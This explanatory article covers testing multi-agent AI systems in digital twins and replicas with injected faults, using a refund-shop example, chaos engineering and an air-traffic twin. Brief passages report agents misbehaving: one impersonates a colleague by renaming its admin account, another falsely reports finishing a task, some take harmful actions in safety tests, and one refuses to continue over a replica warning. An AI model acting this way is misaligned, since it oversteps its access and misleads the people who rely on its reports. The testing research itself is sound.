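# Continuous testing of multi-agent AI systems in digital twins with injected delays, corrupted messages and malicious agents

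## What are multi-agent systems, digital twins and chaos engineering?

Continuous testing of a multi-agent AI system in a digital twin means repeatedly running a group of AI agents in a simulated copy of the setting where they work, while deliberately disturbing them. Engineers delay some messages, corrupt others, and replace an honest agent with one that sends false information, because agents that work together can fail in ways that testing a single agent doesn't reveal. The method applies two older practices, digital twins from aerospace engineering and chaos engineering from internet services, to a much newer kind of software. As of October 2026, no published system appears to test agents based on language models continuously, in a twin fed with live data, with all of these disturbances, so the evidence comes from studies of the separate parts.

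### Agents that pass work to one another

An agent uses a large language model to pursue a task over several steps, calling tools (such as a database query), sending messages and choosing each action based on the last result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the surrounding program that assembles the text the model receives, carries out its tool calls and keeps track of state. The harness can fail on its own. In 26 of 58 failed runs of an agent team called Magentic-One, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

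A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task and pass requests, results and evidence to one another. For example, an online shop might use one to handle refunds. A customer writes that a $140 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund. A planner agent asks a worker agent to find the order and report anything relevant to the refund. The worker queries the order database and reports to a verifier agent that the grinder cost $140, that it arrived nine days ago, and that the shop has already refunded $60 for it. The verifier checks this evidence against the shop's rules and passes its finding to a decision agent, which has the authority to pay and should refund the remaining $80.

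*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies the messages in such a workflow by what they carry. The planner's message is an action request, the database's reply is an observation, and the worker's report is an evidence handoff. The study compares several topologies, or patterns of who sends messages to whom. The refund team forms a chain, or sequential topology, in which each agent receives messages only from the one before it, so the decision agent has no other way to learn about the $60. A hierarchical topology routes the work through a coordinating agent, and a flat one lets agents reach one another more directly.

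That dependence sets a team apart from a single agent. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how an agent that handles most tasks well can make an unexpected mistake and pass the result to the next agent, which builds on it. Several practitioners surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) reported misread messages, circular dependencies between tasks and breakdowns of coordination, and one of them ranked coordination above individual tool failures as a source of problems. These are impressions rather than counts, but they fit the refund team, where every agent could pass its own test and the shop could still pay the wrong sum.

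### Faults, errors and failures

Dependable computing, the engineering of systems that people can justifiably trust, has precise terms for the stages of such a mishap. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error.

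Suppose the worker loses its connection while sending its report, and the final clause about the earlier $60 never arrives. The lost connection is the fault. The verifier's resulting incomplete record of the order is the error, and the decision agent's $140 payment is the failure.

An error does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system, and in this example the customer still gets $80 if the verifier queries the database itself. They add that an external fault can do harm only if the system already has a weakness, which is itself an internal fault. Here, the verifier accepts reports without checking that they are complete. Engineers can fix this once a test exposes it, even though they can't prevent connections from dropping. An agent that deliberately sends false information about the order also counts as a fault.

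In a long run, a fault can occur well before the failure it leads to. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was and then copy it. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Across 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, a message or observation contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated each run only once, so the percentages may be imprecise. Because every run in the sample had failed, the figures don't measure how often agents catch an error in time.

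Messages are part of the difficulty. Ordinary distributed systems, in which programs on separate machines cooperate over a network, are built on the assumption that damage to a message can usually be detected. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message's bits. The receiver repeats the computation and rejects the message if the numbers differ. Timers detect messages that never arrive, and the sender resends them. The programs also require fixed fields in a fixed format, so a missing field, such as an amount, typically causes an immediate error.

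Agents often write to one another in open-ended prose, which can still read normally after part of it is lost. For example, "The grinder cost $140 and arrived nine days ago" is a complete sentence, and nothing in its form shows that a clause about $60 once followed. Checksums can detect bits changed in transit, but not that a harness shortened the report to fit a length limit or attached last week's report to today's order. Zhou and colleagues therefore distinguish successful delivery from valid information, since a message can remain readable to the receiving program while its content is incomplete, out of date or about a different task. Wang and colleagues similarly note that an integrity check on stored data can confirm that nobody has altered an item, but not that the item was true when an agent saved it or that it applies to the task at hand.

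In the experiments of Zhou and colleagues, most failures with complete detection records gave some immediate signal, but 20.7% gave none. Where the fault had removed part of a message's content, the share without a signal rose to 76.2%. Fixed message fields only partly solve this problem, because a compulsory field for earlier refunds would expose a missing entry but not a wrong figure.

### Digital twins and replicas

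Engineers need somewhere to test the refund team under such faults without paying real customers the wrong sums. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) defines a simulation as an imitation of a system that could exist in the real world. A digital twin is narrower, because it imitates a particular system that does exist and is kept up to date with data from that system. A simulated shop might have plausible orders and refund rules, while a digital twin of a real shop would have that shop's current rules, the current state of its orders and its services' response times from this morning.

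According to the National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the term "digital twin" emerged around 2010 during technology planning at NASA, and much of the early work tracked the condition of individual airframes and aircraft engines to predict when they would need maintenance. Under the definition that the National Academies adopted, a digital twin must mimic the structure and behaviour of a real system, be updated with data from that system, be able to predict, and inform decisions, with information flowing both ways between the twin and the system.

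A widely used scheme sorts digital copies by how closely they connect to the original. Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues (2018) applied it to the manufacturing literature in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, and *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains it with a car. A computer-aided design drawing of the car is a digital model because it has no automatic data link to the car. The speed and mileage on the dashboard are a digital shadow because they follow the car automatically, but altering the display would not alter the car. In a digital twin, data also flow back automatically, so a change to the copy changes the car.

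Definitions differ on whether a digital twin must send information back to the real system automatically. In a test, an automatic return path could let a corrupted message in the copy alter a real refund, so it is better for an engineer to study the result and repair the live system. The National Academies' definition allows people to carry the information back in this way, and *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* (2026) counts recommendations among the outputs that a twin may return. Under the stricter scheme, which requires an automatic return path, the same test environment would be a digital shadow. Both a shadow and a twin need a feed from the real system.

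A copy of a service or environment is a replica if it receives no such feed, however accurate the copy is. Many products and papers use "twin" for a replica, and others use it for a shadow. Kritzinger and colleagues found few publications on full twins and more on models and shadows. A later review, *Digital Twin* (2019), compared the level of integration that publications claimed with the level they had reached. *Toward Reproducibility of Digital Twin Research* (2024) says that what people present as a twin is often a shadow.

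The looser usage of "digital twin" also appears in the testing of software that works with AI agents. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* is a set of clones of Okta, Jira, Slack and three Google services. Its engineers built the clones from the services' published interfaces and from unusual cases they had observed, then compared them with the live services until they found no more differences in behaviour. StrongDM reports running thousands of scenarios an hour against the clones, including failures that would be dangerous or impossible to provoke in the real services. It doesn't describe a continuing feed of data from those services, so the clones are replicas rather than digital twins in the strict sense.

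A replica may be adequate for a test when its builders check it, but become outdated when the original changes, for instance when the shop shortens its refund period and the copy keeps the old one. According to Liu and David (2025), in *AI Simulation by Digital Twins*, the advantage of a twin is that its link to the real system lets operators collect fresh observations and update the simulator. The link alone does not guarantee high fidelity, meaning that the copy behaves much like the original in the respects the test depends on.

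### Chaos engineering

Chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately disturbing a working system, took shape at Netflix after the company moved its video service to rented machines in Amazon's cloud, any of which could become unavailable without notice. Coding Horror's *Working with the Chaos Monkey* (2011) quotes Netflix's engineering blog on how the company designed each part to keep working when the parts it depended on failed. If the recommendation system went down, customers would get poorer suggestions but still receive a response.

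A system designed to tolerate failures still needs testing to show that the design works. *The Netflix Simian Army* (Netflix, 2011) compares such testing to puncturing a tyre in the driveway every week to practise fitting the spare. Netflix's Chaos Monkey applied this idea to software. Every hour during working hours, when engineers were at hand, it went through the running services and shut down machines at random, as ACM Queue describes. A companion tool, Latency Monkey, added artificial delays to the messages between services. A long enough delay imitated a complete outage without switching anything off.

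Netflix engineers later turned these habits into a method. In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) define the method as experimenting on a distributed system to build confidence that it can withstand turbulent conditions in production. They test the whole system because some failures arise only from interactions between its parts. In one example, a service returns a temporary error, a cache mistakenly stores it, and other clients that make the same request then receive the error. They ask engineers to run the experiments on the live system and to automate them, because confidence in old results fades as the system changes.

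A chaos engineering experiment begins with the steady state, a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour. Netflix used the number of customers who start a video each second. Engineers then state a hypothesis, such as that this number will stay steady if the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching fails. They make that service fail for a small group of users, leave a control group alone, and compare the two. If the numbers differ, the hypothesis is false and the engineers have found a weakness. *Chaos Engineering of Ethereum Blockchain Clients* (2021) includes repairing the weakness as a step in the method. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a literature review, found that the steady state and the hypothesis were among the most frequent concepts, while running experiments in production was considerably less common.

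The same cycle works for the refund team, with two complications. Counting video starts is a fair measure of health because a video that starts is usually the right one, but a refund that goes through may be for the wrong amount. If the shop's engineers used completed refunds per hour as their steady state, losing the clause about the $60 would make the shop overpay without changing the measure. They would have to measure the share of refunds that end in the correct sum and hypothesise that it stays the same when reports lose their last clause. They would then remove that clause, compare the shares, and repair the verifier if the share fell.

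Agents also vary from run to run even when nobody disturbs them. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks. On a handful of travel bookings without injected faults, one type of agent succeeded in 87.5% of single runs but succeeded twice in a row on only 75% of the tasks. One failed run under disturbance is therefore little evidence that the disturbance caused the failure, and the steady state has to be defined as a rate over many runs.

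Gupta also injected timeouts, rate limits and incomplete responses into the agents' tools, in settings that included customer support and product returns, but each agent worked alone. *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, 2025) describes a doctoral project to adapt the whole chaos engineering method to teams of agents, first in isolated environments and then with an industrial partner. The project is due to finish in December 2028.

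## How is a simulated copy of the agents' working environment built?

A chaos experiment on the refund team needs a simulated shop where the agents can issue refunds without moving real money. Each copied service must give the right replies and keep track of what each request changes. Its inner workings can differ from the original's, which makes it easier to build, because the agents interact with a service only through requests and replies. Engineers also need consistent data, simulated customers who write in, a clock, a channel for the agents' messages, and a way to reset everything to the same starting state.

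### Copying the services

Programs reach a service through its application programming interface (API), the set of requests that it accepts. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, copied the APIs of four office products: the messaging service Slack, the file store Box, the project tracker Linear, and Google Calendar. They describe a service as a function that takes a request r and the service's present state S, and returns a new state S′ and an output O:

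f(r, S) = (S′, O)

A replica counts as equivalent if it returns the same result as the original for every state and every request that the test tasks involve. Ignoring all other requests keeps the job manageable. The tasks span 108 endpoints (an endpoint is one kind of request, such as posting a message). Pysklo and colleagues also leave out notifications and caching, arguing that an agent can't see them. That is reasonable for the single agents they tested but riskier for a team. In the refund shop, a notification might trigger the verifier's work, and an outdated cache might lead the worker to conclude that no earlier refund exists.

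Each replica keeps its state in a database, so every action adds, changes or deletes rows in a table. When an agent sends a request to Slack's real address, the surrounding software redirects it to the replica, and the agent's code stays the same. Agent-Diff copies the tables before and after each run and compares them. The task's writer lists the changes it should produce, and any other change fails the run, except in fields such as timestamps that the grader may ignore. For the refund team, a run would pass if it added one refund of $80 to the grinder's order. It would fail if it paid $140, or if it paid the right $80 but also canceled the customer's next order.

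Without API documentation, nine models scored between 38.0 and 88.1 out of 100 on 224 tasks. In one failed run, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 had to organise files into a shared hub. It tried the wrong part of Box's API, got empty replies and reported that it had finished. A grader that relied on the agent's report would have passed the run.

Every run starts with a fresh database filled from the same template, so a run with injected faults and a run without them can begin with identical orders and balances. Data left over from an earlier run can't cause differences between the two.

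Documentation is enough to draft a replica of a service, but real services also behave in ways their documentation doesn't mention. For *CLAWSBENCH*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) built replicas of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. They recorded 169 pairs of requests and responses from real accounts and compared the replicas' responses with the real ones, checking which fields a response contains, what type of value each field holds, and what a request changes. This produced 328 automated tests and exposed 11 recurring classes of bug in the replicas and 65 quirks of the real services.

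The most common bug was a replica that returned a whole record after a change when the real service returned only a few fields. Another was a fixed value in a field that the real service recalculates. In the refund shop, this second bug would leave the amount still refundable at $140 after the shop had paid $60, and the team would overpay because of an error that exists only in the test. Li and colleagues fixed all 11 classes of bug before they tested any agents. Their replicas cover 62 of Gmail's 67 API methods but only 45 of Slack's 83.

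Six models in four harnesses then attempted 44 tasks in 7,224 runs. Agents given written guides to the services and a set of general rules completed 39% to 64% of the ordinary tasks and took a harmful action in 7% to 33% of the runs that tested safety. Without them, success rates were 0% to 8% on OpenClaw, the only harness that all six models used. A copy of the refund shop therefore has to include the guides that the live agents read.

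The replicas also displayed a warning that authentication was off. After reading it, GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw refused to continue in 39 runs, while the same model in another harness carried on. GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw had the lowest rate of harmful actions, 7%, partly because of these refusals, so that rate partly reflects the model's reaction to an artifact of the replica.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the replicas have no rate limits, delays or simultaneous users, which is the larger gap for tests with disturbances. Each service also runs separately and shares no state with the others, so their data must be consistent from the start.

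### Filling the copies with data

In a real shop, several systems record the same sale. The grinder appears in the order database, the payment provider's records and the customer's support ticket, and an agent that compares them should find the same $60 refund in each. If engineers write test data for each replica separately, the records will eventually become inconsistent. Copying the live shop's records would avoid this but expose customers' private details.

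*The Era by Eon Benchmark* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by generating a fictional company. An engineer chooses four parameters (the industry, the company's size, its business model and the applications it uses) and a seed, a number that fixes every random choice. The generator creates the staff first, then the customers, then sales, support tickets, recorded calls and messages, so that later records can refer to earlier ones. Simulators of 66 products, including the sales system Salesforce and the support desk Zendesk, each present the company data that the real product would hold, in that product's format. Each simulator rebuilds the company from the same parameters and seed, so their records match even though they never exchange data.

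Since the program has all the records, it can also compute the correct answer to a question about them. But agents may not be able to find that answer with the interfaces they have. For example, one early question linked recorded calls to contacts through an internal number that the call system doesn't show. Gruenbaum and colleagues now audit the answers by reading the underlying facts through the same interfaces that agents use.

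The developers measured realism with a scorecard that compares details such as ticket priorities and working hours with published statistics and with operational data from Eon, the company behind the benchmark. As they revised the generator, the mean score over 23 fictional companies rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100, and the share of records that a separate detector flagged as artificial fell from 55.2% to zero. They also used the scorecard and the detector to decide what to revise, so part of the gain is to be expected from tuning to these measures. Scoring each change on a seed kept out of development guards against tuning to particular companies, but it can't correct errors in the scorecard's target values, some of which are estimates.

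Nine models each answered 33 questions about one of these companies three times, with accuracy between 42.4% and 76.8%. Only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. A more basic limitation for the refund team is that the simulators reject any request that would change data, so a decision agent could look up the grinder but not refund it. The generated records would be more useful as the starting contents of databases that agents can alter, such as Agent-Diff's.

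### Customers, a clock and a message channel

Agent-Diff, ClawsBench and the Era by Eon benchmark all test one agent at a time. A simulator from another field has several of the parts that a team of agents would need. In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) simulate a service like TikTok to predict the effects of a change in its policies. They call the simulator a digital twin, although it imitates short-video platforms in general rather than one company's platform.

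Its simulated users have fixed traits, but their preferences drift with what they watch. Most of their behaviour comes from formulas that need little computation. For example, a user skips a video if its opening is too weak, and otherwise watches for a random time that depends on how well the video matches the user's interests. Language models can optionally handle work that needs text or planning, such as writing a user's background, and must answer in a fixed format.

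Simulated customers for the refund shop could follow the same division. A script can supply the first message about the broken grinder. If an agent asks whether the customer has already received any money, a language model can improvise the reply. The model should have a list of what the customer knows, including the $60, or it may make something up. According to *Gecko* (2026), *τ-bench* already emulates such conversations for an airline and a retailer. Outside agents, such as a courier's delivery-confirmation agent, need to be simulated in a similar way.

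The shop also needs its own clock because refund rules depend on dates. The grinder arrived nine days ago. If the test used the computer's real clock, that would become 39 days when the test ran a month later, and the correct answer might change from $80 to nothing. In the simulator of Zhang and colleagues, a central program advances simulated time and triggers the events in turn. Such a clock could also instantly skip the three days a bank transfer takes. Language models take real seconds to reply, so engineers must decide how much simulated time passes while they do. If none passes, slow agents will never be late, and a test of delays will miss some of the problems it should find.

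The parts of the video simulator communicate through a shared channel that carries 23 types of event. A log records every event in order, and its entries cannot be edited later, so researchers can replay a run. To compare two policies, they hold everything else in the simulated world fixed, much as a faulted run differs from a clean one only in the injected fault.

In the refund shop, every message between agents would pass through such a channel, and the log would record both what one agent sent and what the next received. Testers could use the final database to see that the shop paid $140, and the log to find where the clause about the $60 disappeared. The channel should carry the agents' prose unchanged. Converting their reports into events with fixed fields would add a required field for earlier refunds, and the copy would no longer reproduce the live team's weakness, which is that agents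 can leave those refunds out.

### Services imitated by a language model

Coding every service by hand is slow. *Gecko* points out that hand-written tools are precise for the cases their designers had in mind but hard to extend to others. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) adds that real APIs are expensive and unstable, and that custom-built tools take a lot of expert labour. It instead uses a free language model with 8 billion parameters to simulate the whole environment, including its users. To imitate a service this way, engineers give the model a description of the tool and ask for the reply the real tool would send.

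This extends coverage quickly, since a new service needs a new description and little new code, but the model may make things up. *SynthTools* (2025) gives the imitating model a record of the current task and has it answer consistently with that record. When a valid request concerns something outside the record, the model still produces a realistic reply. This is harmless if a test just needs a plausible courier, but if the worker looks up a second order and the model makes up a refund on it, the team may fail because of a fault that nobody injected.

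*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses a model to imitate a command line and file system without access to the real files, so the model can produce a correctly formatted file list that names the wrong files. Its evaluation compares each imitated reply with the real one on format, verifiable facts, and consistency with earlier steps. *EnvSimBench* (2026) also tests the simulator instead of the agent, measuring whether a language model can reliably replace coded tools.

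Simulators written in code can also include invented behaviour if their builders work from documentation alone. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checked simulators of 14 tools from the office suite Lark against 50 recorded interactions, half of them successful and half failed. For each comparison, the simulator started from the same state as the real tool. A version based only on documentation had an F1 score of 53.3%, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false positives and false negatives. It often rejected valid requests because of rules that the real service didn't have, and it returned generic error messages where the real server gave specific codes. The version built from the tools' observed behaviour reproduced the detailed responses.

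Error messages are important in a test with injected faults because agents use them to recover. In Agent-Diff, agents with the relevant documentation recovered from 54.8% of execution errors, based on a language model's annotations of the runs. Pysklo and colleagues suggest that they did this by reading the error message and trying again. A vague message from an imitated service could therefore make agents look more fragile than they are.

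Coded replicas also make tests easier to repeat, because they can give the same reply every time they receive the same request in the same state. A service imitated by a model may vary its replies, so a clean run and a faulted run could end differently for reasons unrelated to the fault. Engineers can average out some of this variation with more runs, but every tool call to an imitated service needs its own model call. The models in Agent-Diff cost between $0.01 and $0.22 per run with coded services, and imitated services would add to that.

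A language model can also help build a replica without taking part in the tests. Gruenbaum and colleagues have a model design the tables for the fictional company's internal databases once, and ordinary code then fills them from the seed. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* lists several other projects that automatically generate executable code and local databases. Other designs mix code and models. *Gecko* checks that a request is valid before a generator writes the reply, and tracks the state of the task separately. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) uses fixed rules behind some simulated tools and language models behind others. For the refund shop, code is better for orders and payments because the grade depends on them, while a model can play the customer.

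### From replica to twin

The replica starts to go out of date as soon as its builders finish it. Li and colleagues captured real responses between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of testing the agents, and a single command repeats the capture and comparison. If the shop's engineers ran such a command every night, they would notice when a service changed its replies. Traffic recorded from the live shop would also supply the requests that real agents send and the services' response times.

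A twin also needs to be kept up to date with the real system. Liu and David surveyed 22 approaches that use digital copies to train AI, mostly for communication networks and robots. Eleven update the simulator automatically from observations of the real system, two update it on demand, and nine don't update it. Seven of those nine still count as full digital twins in the survey's classification because they have a two-way link to the real system, even though they don't use it to update the simulator. However, the original papers often gave few details of their simulators, so some may have left out an update mechanism.

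Updating on demand handles queries about situations for which the simulator can't give reliable answers. In one surveyed approach, if the AI under training queried a state for which the simulator had little or no data, the twin would sample the real system and update its model. Depending on the design, training either waits for the new data or continues in the meantime.

Suppose a customer wants a refund for the grinder, which they bought partly with a gift card, and the copied payment service has no data on such refunds. A replica would return an error or a guess, whereas a twin could flag the request, find out how the real service responds and store the result. Because experiments on the live service could move real money, the engineers would do better to look for a past gift-card refund or use a test account.

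If the twin kept updating, new orders that arrived between the clean run and the faulted run would spoil the comparison. Engineers can avoid this by using one frozen snapshot of the twin for both runs and taking a new snapshot for the next round. The Era by Eon benchmark uses a simple version of this method. One saved state holds a fictional company's full history, the next adds another day of changes, and the program recomputes the correct answers for each state.

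### What the refund team needs

The copy of the shop must contain everything that can affect the grinder's refund between the customer's first message and the payment, including details that are easy to overlook. For example, if the live harness shortens long reports, a copy with a higher length limit will never lose the clause about the $60. The table lists these parts and a way to keep each one current if the shop wants a twin.

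| What to copy | What it must hold for the grinder refund | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Order database | The $140 price, the delivery date and the earlier $60 refund | Regular snapshots of live orders, with personal details replaced |
| Payment service | The amount still refundable, rate limits and exact error codes | Recorded real responses, and a test account for unfamiliar cases |
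| Shop rules | The refund period and each agent's authority to pay | A new copy whenever the shop changes a rule |
| Customer and courier | The complaint, the delivery record and facts for answering questions | Patterns from recent support tickets |
| Agents and harnesses | The same models, instructions, service guides and length limits as in the live team | The versions now in use |
| Message channel | The full text, sender, recipient and timing of every message | Delays measured in the live system |
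| Clock | A date nine days after delivery, and the time that each reply takes | The date of the latest snapshot |
| Reset and grading | The saved starting state, the seed and the expected change: one $80 refund and nothing else | A new expected result for each snapshot |

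## How can one tell whether the copy is close enough to reality?

A copy of the refund shop can be good enough for one question and misleading for another. Suppose the engineers want to know whether a second verifier is worth its cost. In the copy, the team pays the wrong sum in 6% of refunds with one verifier and 2% with two. In the live shop, the figures are 15% and 5%. Engineers relying on the copy would choose the better design, but a manager who used it to budget for wrong payments would set aside less than half of what the shop needs.

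A forecasting method at OpenAI shows the same difference between ranking and measuring. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* describes replaying past conversations with a new model before release and counting how often the model does something undesirable. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of behaviour in advance. A summary of the work, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, reports that when the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. Estimating the rate was harder. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the simulation came closer than the previous rate in 8 of 11 such cases, although the previous rate was by definition a poor guess in all of them.

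A copy can also be faithful in one respect and not in another. The response checks in ClawsBench and Agent-Diff cover the interface, testing whether a copied service gives the right reply and makes the right change. Timing is a separate matter, because a copied payment service that always answers immediately will never exceed the agents' time limits. The workload must match too, since a test made up of simple refunds won't show how the agents handle gift cards or a busy Monday. Simulated customers and couriers must also behave realistically, which includes customers forgetting an earlier refund.

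Injected faults must also resemble real ones. When a real payment service times out, it may already have paid the refund and lost only the confirmation, so an agent that retries could refund the customer twice. If the copy instead returned an error before doing anything, the same retry would look safe.

### A digital twin of London's upper airspace

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin for training and testing AI agents that do the work of air traffic controllers. It covers the airspace of the London Area Control Centre, where aircraft fly between the busier zones around airports. Controllers there give pilots instructions, called clearances, that keep aircraft at least five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. The agents use methods such as fixed rules, optimisation and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error),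 while language models only write some of the practice scenarios.

The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Radar gives each aircraft's position, height and speed about every six seconds, and the systems of NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, supply flight plans, clearances and the boundaries of controllers' sectors. Agents receive a weather forecast, but the simulated aircraft fly through a different wind that the agents can't see, so the weather can disrupt an agent's plan as it can a human controller's. Pepper and colleagues also describe a live data feed, but the companion paper, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026), describes the ability to use it as still in development. The published accuracy tests use recorded data.

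Engineers choose one or more sectors for the agents to control. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded tracks until they enter a chosen sector, when the twin starts to simulate them. This makes the surrounding traffic realistic, but it can't react to what an agent does. For example, if an agent delivers an aircraft late to the next sector, no controller there rearranges the other flights unless a person has taken over that sector.

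Simulating an aircraft's response is difficult because two aircraft of the same type can follow the same clearance differently. They carry different loads, and airlines and pilots have different habits. The twin starts from BADA, an industry-standard model that computes a single climb or descent for each aircraft type from the balance of energy. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, the height h changes at the rate

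dh/dt = [(thrust − drag) × V / (m × g)] × f(M)

where V is the airspeed, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. The factor f(M) depends on the speed relative to sound and sets how much of the energy goes into height rather than speed. For descents, the twin replaces BADA's fixed value for drag with

D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ(h) is the average drag at each height, each φ is a typical pattern of deviation in recorded flights, and each α is a random weight. Airspeed has a formula of the same form. The twin draws the weights from a probability distribution fitted to past flights of that aircraft type. Each draw produces a different descent, and the energy equation keeps each descent physically plausible.

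An agent connects through a programming interface, receives the state of the traffic and can reply with 11 kinds of clearance, such as a new heading or a descent to a given level. A simulated pilot carries out the instruction after a realistic delay, and engineers can make the pilot misinterpret it. The twin runs at about ten times real speed for the whole area and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios, so agents can practise for thousands of simulated hours.

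### How the team measured its accuracy

One test started the twin from real traffic in the week of 1 July 2019 and compared its average predictions with what the aircraft did next. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the mean error in airspeed was 16.8 knots, against 23.0 for BADA. The mean error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009 but still more than the minimum rate of descent in UK airspace, which is 500 feet per minute. Keane and colleagues report that the training data came from July to September 2019, so the model may have learned from some of the same flights.

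For a safety test, the simulation must reproduce unusually slow and fast descents as well as the average, because an agent has to cope with them too. Pepper and colleagues therefore compared the full distribution of simulated descent times with that of real flights kept out of the training data. The share of flights that had finished descending by any given time differed by at most 15.8 percentage points between the two groups. Turning one distribution into the other would require shifting the descent times by 31.8 seconds on average. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark for these two measures. For now, they judge whether the distributions look similar and whether newer versions of the model improve on older ones.

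The clearest standard came from the college where NATS trains controllers. The twin reproduces 31 of the college's exercises, and trainees had completed each one 32 times in the college's own simulator. The team replayed the trainees' clearances in the twin and measured the distance between matching aircraft every six seconds. Instructors suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles sideways and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts that trainees must resolve. The average error was well below both limits in all 31 exercises. An average can hide one badly simulated aircraft, so Keane and colleagues propose also checking the largest error on each flight. Because this test compares two simulators, it can't show how closely either matches real aircraft.

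### From measurements to an assurance case

Keane and colleagues organise this evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence to the overall claim that the twin has sufficient accuracy and fidelity for its intended uses. Eleven narrower claims support it, for example that the twin reproduces the uncertainty of real flights. The team divides these claims further by phase of flight and aircraft type. For each piece of evidence, they state their assumptions and explain why they chose a particular measure.

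Engineers check the claims in the order that data moves through the twin. They compare the processed data with the real world, then the twin's replay with the processed data, then the simulated flights with the replay, and finally examine how the agents connect and perform. Checking each stage helps them locate errors. For example, the records often label the clearance "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The engineers use radar data to measure how long the pilot waited, and correct the label. If they made only a single comparison at the end, they might blame the motion model.

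The assurance case is unfinished, and Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin meets its goal. They also leave open whether engineers can assess the twin and the agents separately, because the two together might behave in ways that neither does alone. Rare events such as radio failures and cabin decompressions still need manual set-up, although they are central to any test with injected faults.

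The refund shop's engineers could work in the same order, first checking yesterday's records against the live databases, then replaying yesterday's refunds in the copy, and finally comparing the replies of the simulated services and customers with real ones. They would also confirm that messages between the agents and the copy arrive complete, once and on time, as Keane and colleagues require of their own connection, because messages that don't would add faults to those the engineers inject. Staff who handle refunds could take the college instructors' role and decide which errors are too small to change a decision.

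Office software has no equivalent of the motion model. Physics limits the error in a simulated aircraft descent, even in conditions that the data barely cover. No such law governs how a payment service replies to an unfamiliar request, and the service's owner can change the reply overnight. However, engineers can send a test request to the real service and copy the reply exactly, while they cannot repeat an aircraft's descent in the same wind.

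### Choosing a copy by its effect on the task

Checking each component does not show which errors matter for the agents. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025) studies twins of mobile networks, which combine models of radio signals, users' movements and data traffic. Two twins can have the same average accuracy across these parts and still train agents of very different quality, because the parts interact.

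Tao and colleagues therefore compare a twin with the real network only in what an agent experiences. They record the information an agent receives (the state), its action, the next state, and how well the network performs (the reward). From these records they compute a mismatch score, which measures how far the long-term rewards could diverge if an agent took the same actions in both places. The score also puts an upper limit on how much performance an agent can lose when it moves to the real network. This limit rises linearly with the mismatch and with any shortfall in the agent's training.

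Researchers tested the score on a real network with one base station serving a surveillance camera, a gaming laptop and a phone streaming video. They built 100 candidate twins from 36 hours of data, trained an agent in each and ran every agent on the real network. Twins with less mismatch had better worst-case results, but several twins that predicted data traffic accurately still produced poor agents. Choosing the five twins with the lowest mismatch would have produced an agent about as good as the best of the 100, with 95% less training. It would also have reduced the performance lost by trying out inferior agents on the real network by more than 97%.

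The same score can show where extra detail does not help. If a radio map with one-metre resolution has about the same mismatch as one with ten-centimetre resolution, the coarser map is close enough for that task.

The case study is small, and its agent chose from a fixed set of ways to share out radio capacity. For agents based on language models, Tao and colleagues suggest having the model compress each prompt into a short numerical summary and comparing the summaries, but they don't test this. They also collect their records while the network runs normally, and a refund shop's normal records would contain few corrupted messages. A copy could therefore match the shop closely on ordinary days and still respond unrealistically when a message loses its last clause.

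### When the real system changes

The airspace twin keeps dated versions of its sector boundaries, so a replay of a past day uses that day's boundaries. For live use, Keane and colleagues plan to monitor how old the incoming data are and whether the traffic stays within the conditions the twin covers. If it doesn't, the twin should warn agents not to trust its predictions.

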